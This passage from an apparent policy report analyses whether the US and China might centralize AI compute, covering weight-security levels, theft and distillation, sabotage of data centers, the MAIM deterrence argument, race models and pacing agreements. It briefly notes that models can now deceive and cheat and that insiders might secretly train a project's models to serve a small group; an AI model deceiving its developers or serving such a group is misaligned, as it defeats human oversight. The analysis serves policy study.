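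The scenario did include Huawei in its separate estimate of China's stock, where two errors roughly cancelled out. It expected Huawei to make 2 million Ascend 910C chips between mid-2025 and mid-2026, each equal to about 0.4 H100e, for a total of 800,000 H100e. Huawei had sold only 907,000 chips by the end of March 2026, but Cottier and Bye rate each at about 0.76 H100e, which gives about 690,000 H100e.

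The predicted merger, by contrast, is not known to have happened by early December 2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance still release their own models and compete for chips. The national computing network remains a marketplace and can't give one developer everyone else's compute. In October 2026, Xi was still warning provinces against rushing into data centers, which doesn't suggest that he has decided to stake everything on AGI.

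There is no sign of anything like the Centralized Development Zone. In the scenario, the zone has enough power for the world's largest single cluster by mid-2026 and 2 million H100e by February 2027. The VNET campus at Ulanqab, one of China's largest AI sites, had about 123,000 H100e in November 2026. DeepSeek's planned site of about 1 gigawatt might partly open in late 2027 at the earliest.

Even if the merger had happened on schedule in mid-2026, the Chinese collective would have started with almost 1.5 million H100e, less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

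A late merger wouldn't refute the whole scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy, but they later clarified that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. If AI progress convinces China's leaders to centralize in 2027 or 2028, they could still direct most new chips to one project. But the missed date weakens the forecast of a 1.7 to 1 ratio at the end of 2027, because a government that began centralizing in early 2027 would have less than a year to do it.

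### The other predictions so far

Aschenbrenner's prediction about clusters has held up well. He expected a cluster with about 1 million H100e and 1 gigawatt in 2026, and Colossus 2 had nearly 1.5 million H100e and 1.2 gigawatts of IT power in November. The government project he predicted isn't due until 2027 or 2028. The White House accord and the Genesis Mission show growing federal involvement, but neither has given the government command of a leading developer.

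*Europe 2031* predicted that the United States would start rationing access to compute in 2029. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* reports that two days after the scenario's publication, the US government demanded that Anthropic keep its newest Fable model from foreign citizens and anyone outside the country. Restricting one model is a much smaller step than rationing compute by country, but it shows that the US government can control access long before it merges any companies.

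The Plateau scenario looks wrong about capability so far. It has progress slowing by 2026, but METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. American development has stayed divided, as in the scenario, but for a different reason. Several companies have been able to raise enough money to keep building frontier models, which could change if one company's lead grew or investors lost patience with the others.

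## Espionage, sabotage and strikes against a central project

Merging a country's AI projects leaves spies with fewer organizations to break into, but a single theft or attack can then do more damage. A thief has to succeed only once to get a frontier model, while a saboteur has to disable most of a country's compute to stop its AI research. Merging can therefore make a country safer from theft but more exposed to sabotage.

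### How well developers protect their models

Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but anyone who copies its weights can run it without paying for the training. In a 2024 report for the research organization RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for model weights. Level 1 stops only amateurs. Level 3 is likely to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and level 4 is likely to stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers. Level 5 could plausibly stop most of those hackers' top-priority operations.

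RAND (2024) estimates that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software around a model, compared with more than 80% for the most capable states.

Two unnamed people told the *Financial Times* in December 2026 that the leading American developers are at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary from earlier in the year, made a similar judgement and listed several lapses at Anthropic. In April, for example, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the restricted Mythos Preview model.

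Even level 3 would take a developer six to 12 months to reach, according to RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which sets out 262 security controls for it. Level 5 is much further off. The first version of a standard for it, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues' *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), came out only in May. Level 5 would involve measures such as a completely isolated network, and some of the technology it requires didn't exist when RAND defined the levels.

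Google DeepMind's policy recommends roughly level 4 security once humans are basically out of the loop in AI research, according to AI Lab Watch. If a takeoff began soon, the leading projects would probably enter it with weaker security than that.

### One target or five

According to Forethought, a merged project might be harder to steal from because it would have fewer security systems that could fail, and more money and closer government help to protect them. But a foreign state would also try harder, and perhaps earlier, before the defenses were ready. A very large project might even have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate firms had.

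Suppose a rival state has a 20% chance each year of stealing the model weights from each of five firms, and the attempts are independent. It then has a 67% chance each year of stealing at least one firm's weights. Merging the firms lowers this to 20% if security stays the same, so the rival's extra effort against the merged project would have to more than triple the risk to cancel the benefit.

But the five models aren't equally valuable. If only the leading firm's model matters, the chance of losing it was already 20% before the merger, and the merger helps only if it improves that firm's security. Forethought similarly expects centralization to do more to keep models away from weaker attackers than from China. It leaves the overall effect open, partly because the government could provide strong security to several separate projects.

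The merger itself would probably be risky, because engineers would be connecting systems that rival companies had kept apart, and many staff would need access before security officers had finished vetting them. RAND advises developers to keep model weights on a few closely monitored systems, but a pooled project has to put a copy at every site that runs the model.

### What a thief gains

Model weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them and copying them secretly is difficult, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out. Research ideas are much easier to steal. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account while building AI companies in China, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race*. A jury later convicted him of economic espionage.

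In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) identify 44 ways ideas can leak, including casual conversations and conference talks. Their main defense is compartmentalization, which limits each person to part of the research. The strictest versions also restrict travel and communication. But one of the main reasons to merge projects is to let researchers use one another's results, so a merged project with very strong security might gain less research speed than the earlier estimates suggest.

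Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into its developer's systems. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. American security agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies have done this on a large scale since at least late 2024, as reported in Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Protecting the weights doesn't prevent distillation. A state project without outside customers would prevent it, but a merged company that kept selling its best model would remain exposed.

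Theft can erase a lead in models very quickly, but it doesn't give the thief more chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that better methods have made training roughly three times as efficient each year. If the leader has five times as many chips as its rival and methods that are a year ahead, its effective advantage is about 15 to 1. If the rival steals all of the leader's methods, that advantage falls to 5 to 1.

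After the theft, the rival has to run its AI researchers and their experiments on a fifth as many chips as the leader. If λ is 0.5, the leader does research 2.2 times as fast and is about six and a half months ahead again after a year, so the rival would have to keep stealing to keep up.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000, according to a leak cited in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. A stolen model would spare him that training run, but he would still lack the chips for the next one.

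The gap between American and Chinese models is already much smaller than the gap in chips. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American compute at roughly 16 times China's, but Chinese models only about six months behind. The compute estimate probably leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Still, the comparison suggests that ideas and abilities spread between the two countries much more easily than chips do.

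### Large campuses as targets

Nobody can hide a large AI campus from satellites. A campus also depends on power and cooling equipment that can take years to replace, so an attacker can stop the chips working without destroying them.

Harris and Harris (2025) conclude in *America's Superintelligence Project* that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion AI data center out of action for more than half a year. The two, whose company Gladstone AI studies the national security risks of AI, interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year and toured one AI data center with former special forces operators in November 2024. One operator judged that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component there. The site's security lead said that repairs would take at least six months and possibly a year.

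The evidence for this is thin, consisting of expert opinions about one site, and nobody tested the attack. The interviewees are anonymous. The published version omits the component and the method for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell how many other sites share the problem. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* adds that the investigators heard of an attempted attack on a component at a similar data center, but gives no details that would let readers verify it.

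The estimated repair time is more convincing than the cost given for the attack, because it came from someone responsible for the site and fits the long delivery times for electrical equipment. Harris and Harris also say that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack. If so, the vulnerability is due more to neglect than to any permanent weakness of large sites.

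American data centers aren't officially classed as critical infrastructure. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) finds that, as a result, no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on one. A national project would presumably get a lead agency, which is one of the clearer security benefits of government involvement.

### The strikes in the Gulf

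Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers in 2026 are better evidence, because much of the damage has been publicly reported. On 1 March, after the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran, drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

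Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and cut power to its equipment, and that water used to suppress fires had caused further damage, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 April, Amazon expected recovery in the Emirates to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

By mid-September, Amazon still had no completion date. It was telling customers to move to other regions, according to *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* in Tom's Hardware. Cruise missiles had also hit the Bahrain site months after the drones, and Iranian state media claimed the site was destroyed. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that customers permanently lost data in both countries.

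So an outage of more than six months is realistic, at least during a war. The strikes are weaker evidence of how exposed an American or Chinese AI campus would be, because Amazon's sites were ordinary cloud data centers within easy range of Iran. A site in Texas or Inner Mongolia is much harder to reach from abroad, though distance gives less protection against saboteurs already in the country.

The strikes also seem to have made the Gulf less attractive for AI compute. Emirati officials have hinted at underground data centers. OpenAI was due to take a fifth of a 5-gigawatt complex there but had not signed a lease by September.

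### Spreading chips over several sites

Suppose a project has a 20% chance of losing any given site. It keeps 80% of its compute on average, whether it puts all of it at one site or divides it equally among five. But using five sites reduces the chance of losing everything from 20% to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, if the losses are independent.

| Compute that survives | Chance with one site | Chance with five sites |
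|---|---|---|
| All of it | 80% | 33% |
| At least 80% | 80% | 74% |
| At least 60% | 80% | 94% |
| None | 20% | 0.03% |

A project that can manage with 60% of its compute is much safer with five sites than with one, but a project that needs at least 80% to stay ahead of a rival has a slightly better chance with one. Dispersal therefore suits a country with a comfortable lead better than one that has barely reached parity by pooling almost all its chips.

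The 0.03% figure is far too optimistic for an attack by a state. Fires and lone saboteurs might hit sites more or less independently, but a military can strike several on the same day. Amazon divides its Emirati cloud region into three zones so that a failure in one shouldn't affect the others, but the March strikes took two offline at once.

If a quarter of each site's risk comes from events that would disable all five together, the project still keeps 80% of its compute on average, but its chance of losing all of it rises to 5%. That is more than 150 times the chance if the sites failed independently. If every attack disables either all the sites or none, the chance is back at 20%, and dispersal does not reduce the risk of total loss.

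Cyberattacks are especially likely to affect many sites, since one flaw in shared software can expose all of them. Pooling compute in one project can therefore add risk even if no chips move. Five rival firms have different staff, software and accounts, while a merged project would benefit from common systems that let its sites work together. But separate firms also share some weaknesses. Harris and Harris note that one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the world's chips for monitoring and managing servers.

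A pooled American project would start out spread across many sites, because even the largest campus has only a small part of the country's compute. Berg and Ho's single site would give up the protection of dispersal, as would the Centralized Development Zone in *AI 2027*. But dispersal also makes large training runs harder, and each additional copy of the weights creates another opportunity for theft.

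If a project's stock of chips was growing 2.5-fold a year and it lost a fifth of them, the chips it already expected to receive would replace the loss in about two and a half months, provided it had other sites with power. That delay would be minor in a long competition but might decide the outcome of a six-month takeoff.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a central project would invite attack and that the threat of attack should stop states from trying to dominate one another with AI. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument has roughly five premises:

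1. A state that controlled superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of one would endanger them too.
2. Rivals can detect such a project before it succeeds.
3. They can disable it, preferably without starting a war.
4. The project can't protect itself well enough to stop them.
5. Because each state knows this, it would rather hold back than have its project attacked.

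Even if superintelligence would be as powerful as the first premise requires, leaders won't risk a confrontation unless they believe this. Xi's warnings against rushing into data centers suggest that China's leaders may not yet believe it.

Satellites can show a campus growing, but not whether its chips are serving customers or automating AI research. METR needed 11 weeks and access to Anthropic's internal data to assess how much research there had sped up. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to get this kind of information by hacking researchers' phones and messages, which is plausible given the developers' current security. They also propose inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is following agreed limits. A government that publicly merged its AI companies would make detection much easier, because rivals would have good reason to suspect a bid for dominance.

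Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalating series of actions for disabling a project. It starts with espionage and covert sabotage, such as secretly making a training run perform badly. Next come open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centers or power plants, and finally wider hostilities. They consider strikes a last resort and probably unnecessary. Their precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It is a mixed precedent because Iran's enrichment programme continued.

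Underground data centers might protect a project from missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building them would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers would still threaten the project, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. The delay is probably a stronger objection than the cost, since a determined superpower could probably find the money over a few years.

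*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether projects with state backing would remain so vulnerable to hackers, especially if AI improves surveillance and makes covert sabotage harder. If they didn't remain vulnerable, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A Chinese missile strike on American soil would risk nuclear war, so American leaders might not believe the threat. Iran's attack doesn't settle whether such a threat is credible, because it came during a war and hit an American company's property in other countries.

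Harris and Harris want the United States to build a new, highly secure data center for any national project, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. They argue that a project that seemed safe from sabotage would frighten rivals into acting early.

Dispersal also weakens the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a compound in the American desert, which a rival could disable with one successful attack. If a project used 15 sites owned by several companies, a rival would have to strike most of them and disrupt service for many ordinary customers, which would look much more like the start of a war. A cyberattack on the project's common software might still work, but sabotage would then depend more on secret methods that the defender might discover and block.

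Hendrycks and colleagues claim that AI superpowers are already in this standoff. If so, it has had little visible effect. Several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and no state is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's training run. Sabotage could have gone unnoticed, though, since training runs often go wrong on their own and a good saboteur would leave few signs. Rivals may also see less reason to act while American compute is divided among five firms than if the government merged those firms.

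A poorer country might also find sabotage easier than pooling. If OpenAI had lost a fifth of its compute at the end of 2025, the share of chips inside its borders that China needed to pool to match OpenAI would have fallen from 87% to 70%. But China would have been exposed to the same tactic. If it had pooled 87% of its chips and then lost a fifth of that project's compute, the project would have fallen well short of OpenAI, and China would have had too few chips elsewhere in the country to make up the difference.

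## How a rival's response changes the result

In the invented example, country A has 10 million H100e and country B, the poorer country, has 2.5 million. Each country either divides its stock equally among five projects or pools 80% of it in one, so there are four possible outcomes. B's largest project matches A's only if B pools its chips and A does not.

| Who pools | A's largest project (H100e) | B's largest project (H100e) | Ratio |
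|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 million | 0.5 million | 4 to 1 |
| Only B | 2 million | 2 million | 1 to 1 |
| Only A | 8 million | 0.5 million | 16 to 1 |
| Both | 8 million | 2 million | 4 to 1 |

If both countries pool the same share of their compute, the ratio between their largest projects equals the ratio between their national stocks. So B has parity only until A responds, and A could end it by merging just two of its five firms.

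If leaders care only about this ratio, each country does better by pooling, whatever the other does. But if both pool, the ratio returns to what it was, and both countries are left with less competition and disrupted services. Each project also has four times the compute it had before, so with a λ of 0.5, both do research about twice as fast, which leaves less time to deal with the risks.

The estimates for the end of 2025 follow a similar pattern. OpenAI had 2.6 to 4.4 times as much compute as ByteDance's AI project. If China alone had pooled 80% of the compute its firms could use, its project would have had almost 30% more compute than OpenAI. If the five American developers had then merged, they would have had 2.7 times as much compute as the Chinese project.

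The United States could also respond by using its new rental rule to cut off the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. A Chinese project with 80% of China's remaining compute would have had less compute than OpenAI, even without an American merger.

### Why the richer country might not respond in time

A might not notice at first that B was pooling. If the chips stay in the same buildings and only the people who direct them change, satellite images won't show any difference. But the merged companies would stop releasing competing models, and some of their customers would lose service. B could therefore probably hide the extent of its pooling for longer than it could hide the pooling itself. A might also pool on suspicion alone, even if B hadn't started.

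Legal delays could add months, and shareholders, staff and customers would probably resist a merger. Some politicians want the government to slow AI development instead. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants it to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Even a long delay in A's response might not let B catch up. If B starts six months behind and both projects do research at the same speed, B is still six months behind when A responds. To close the gap, B would have to learn or steal more from A than A does from B, or use its chips better than A does.

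A might also stay divided on purpose, because its leaders think competition serves the country better.

### The case against one Western project

In an analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider whether Western countries should merge their AGI projects into one. They think a merger would reduce racing among Western firms, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain firms without a merger.

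Competition can also improve safety. Firms have reasons to look for flaws in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top" and says the company has used it in recruitment. New employees tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and those firms then take more interest in those practices. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals toward superintelligence as well as better safety.

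Hadshar and Davidson find it unclear how merging American AI projects would affect the race with China. A larger American lead would reduce the pressure to hurry and leave time to slow down when AI became most dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it politically difficult to slow down once it was ahead.

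The main worry about a single project is that it would concentrate power. Separate firms have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell good models to stay in business. A single project would have no Western competitor, so it could keep its best models to itself. It would also work more closely with the president, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. Someone inside it might secretly train its models to serve a particular person or group, and fewer outside experts would be able to discover this. In the worst case, a small group could take permanent control of the country.

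Laws could limit some of this power. For example, a government could let many companies adapt and sell the project's models, and forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government can reverse such rules, and ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them.

They tentatively judge that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, but they are very unsure. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

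### The case for merging

Their judgement depends partly on whether governments can regulate racing among separate firms. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that there were no new laws by early December 2026, 11 weeks after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down. Without such laws, the realistic alternative to a merger might be five firms racing with little restraint. But a government unable to pass rules for five firms might not run a national project well either.

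The Chinese response could also be weaker than expected. If China had too few chips, or its companies cooperated badly, the American lead would grow. But that lead would improve safety only if the project's leaders used it to slow down.

Views on the size of the risks also matter. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, at under 10%. Someone who put it at 50% might accept a much greater concentration of power to gain more time.

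### Does the number of competitors increase the risk?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives the best-known formal argument for having fewer projects. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. So a team can make up for lower capability by taking more risk.

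A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. A team doesn't care who wins safely when e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the teams all settle on the same safety level:

s = μ / (n × e)

If this is more than 1, they choose full safety. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 80% with five teams and 50% with two. A single team has no reason to take any risk.

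The race becomes more dangerous when all teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows its rival is close behind takes more risk. The winner's safety level then equals its lead in capability over the second team, divided by e. The average chance of disaster rises to 83% with five teams and 67% with two.

More teams generally increase the risk, but if each team knows only its own capability and hardly minds losing, adding teams can make a disaster slightly less likely. The winner of a larger field tends to be more capable, so it needs to take fewer risks to win.

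Suppose five American firms and one Chinese project are competing, and the American firms merge, leaving one project on each side. Cutting the number of teams from six to two would triple the safety level if hostility (e) stayed the same. But if the merger turned commercial rivalry into a contest between states and tripled e, the gain would disappear. Parity also looks dangerous in this model, because neither side has a lead to give up for safety. B's pooling could therefore increase the risk even though it reduced the number of projects.

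The model assumes that more safety always makes a team slower, that one winner takes everything, and that the teams can't make binding agreements. It also draws all capabilities from the same range, so a merged project is no more capable than the firms that formed it. The relation between the leader's margin and its caution seems likely to hold more generally, but the model's percentages aren't forecasts.

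### Shared security and agreed pacing

A government could get some of the benefits of a merger, such as better security, without moving any chips. Securing several projects separately wouldn't increase the largest project's compute, so it would give a rival much less reason to pool its own compute than a merger would.

Companies could also agree to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn from models capable enough to deceive and cheat.

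Antitrust law is an obstacle to such an agreement. Later that month, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The government could protect a coordinated slowdown by approving it as a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, if it accepted that the agreement served national defense.

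On 30 November, Amodei suggested legislation that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Ya Libnan reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass humans. Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control. These statements are more specific than the companies' earlier ones, but they don't bind any company.

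Acting alone, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that it has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work. Smaller research runs continue, so the delay will slow the company by less than six weeks.

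David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objects that large companies can afford the fixed costs of such rules while start-ups can't. This objection is a good argument for exempting small models but a weaker one against limits that apply only to the largest training runs.

Competition from abroad is the greater difficulty. If Chinese models are about six months behind and Chinese developers don't pause, two or three waits of this length could use up the American lead. The lead would probably shrink by less than that, because other research could continue during each wait and Chinese developers learn partly from American models. Amodei wants to keep export controls so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead.

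### An international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to develop its models. The project would fund training runs perhaps 3 to 10 times as large as those that would otherwise happen.

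The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founding members. The United States could block these decisions but would need at least five other founders to pass one.

Half the data centers would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding member could shut them all down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, if this is technically possible. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has succeeded. They might not be enough, since the US government could seize the data centers on its territory and try to disable the shutdown switches.

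China could join the project later, but not as a founder. Any country that stopped training frontier models would get a share of the project's equity, cheap access to restricted versions of its models and a promise not to use AI against that country's sovereignty. A country that kept training them would lose AI-related trade. If China refused, it would face a Western project larger than an American merger could create, and would have at least as much reason to pool its compute as it would in response to an American merger.

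The note tentatively describes such a project as the best feasible option, which seems to conflict with Hadshar and Davidson's judgement against centralizing. Control by several democratic countries might reduce the risk of dictatorship, which concerns them most, but would probably slow decisions. The note says that the necessary bargains are far from current politics, but predicts that they will become more realistic if governments believe that AGI is close.

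### The US-China dialogue at the end of 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI risks. They held their first AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Later that month, they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

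In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An incident channel could also help if one government wrongly suspected the other of preparing a centralized project, though it wouldn't let either government verify the other's answer.

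Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never start a major military operation without human involvement, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump rejected global rules that could hold back AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump also said both leaders wanted regulations, so his position isn't entirely clear.

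None of the announced agreements limits how much compute either country can put into one project. Bessent still wants American laboratories to keep their lead, and the United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they will probably have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
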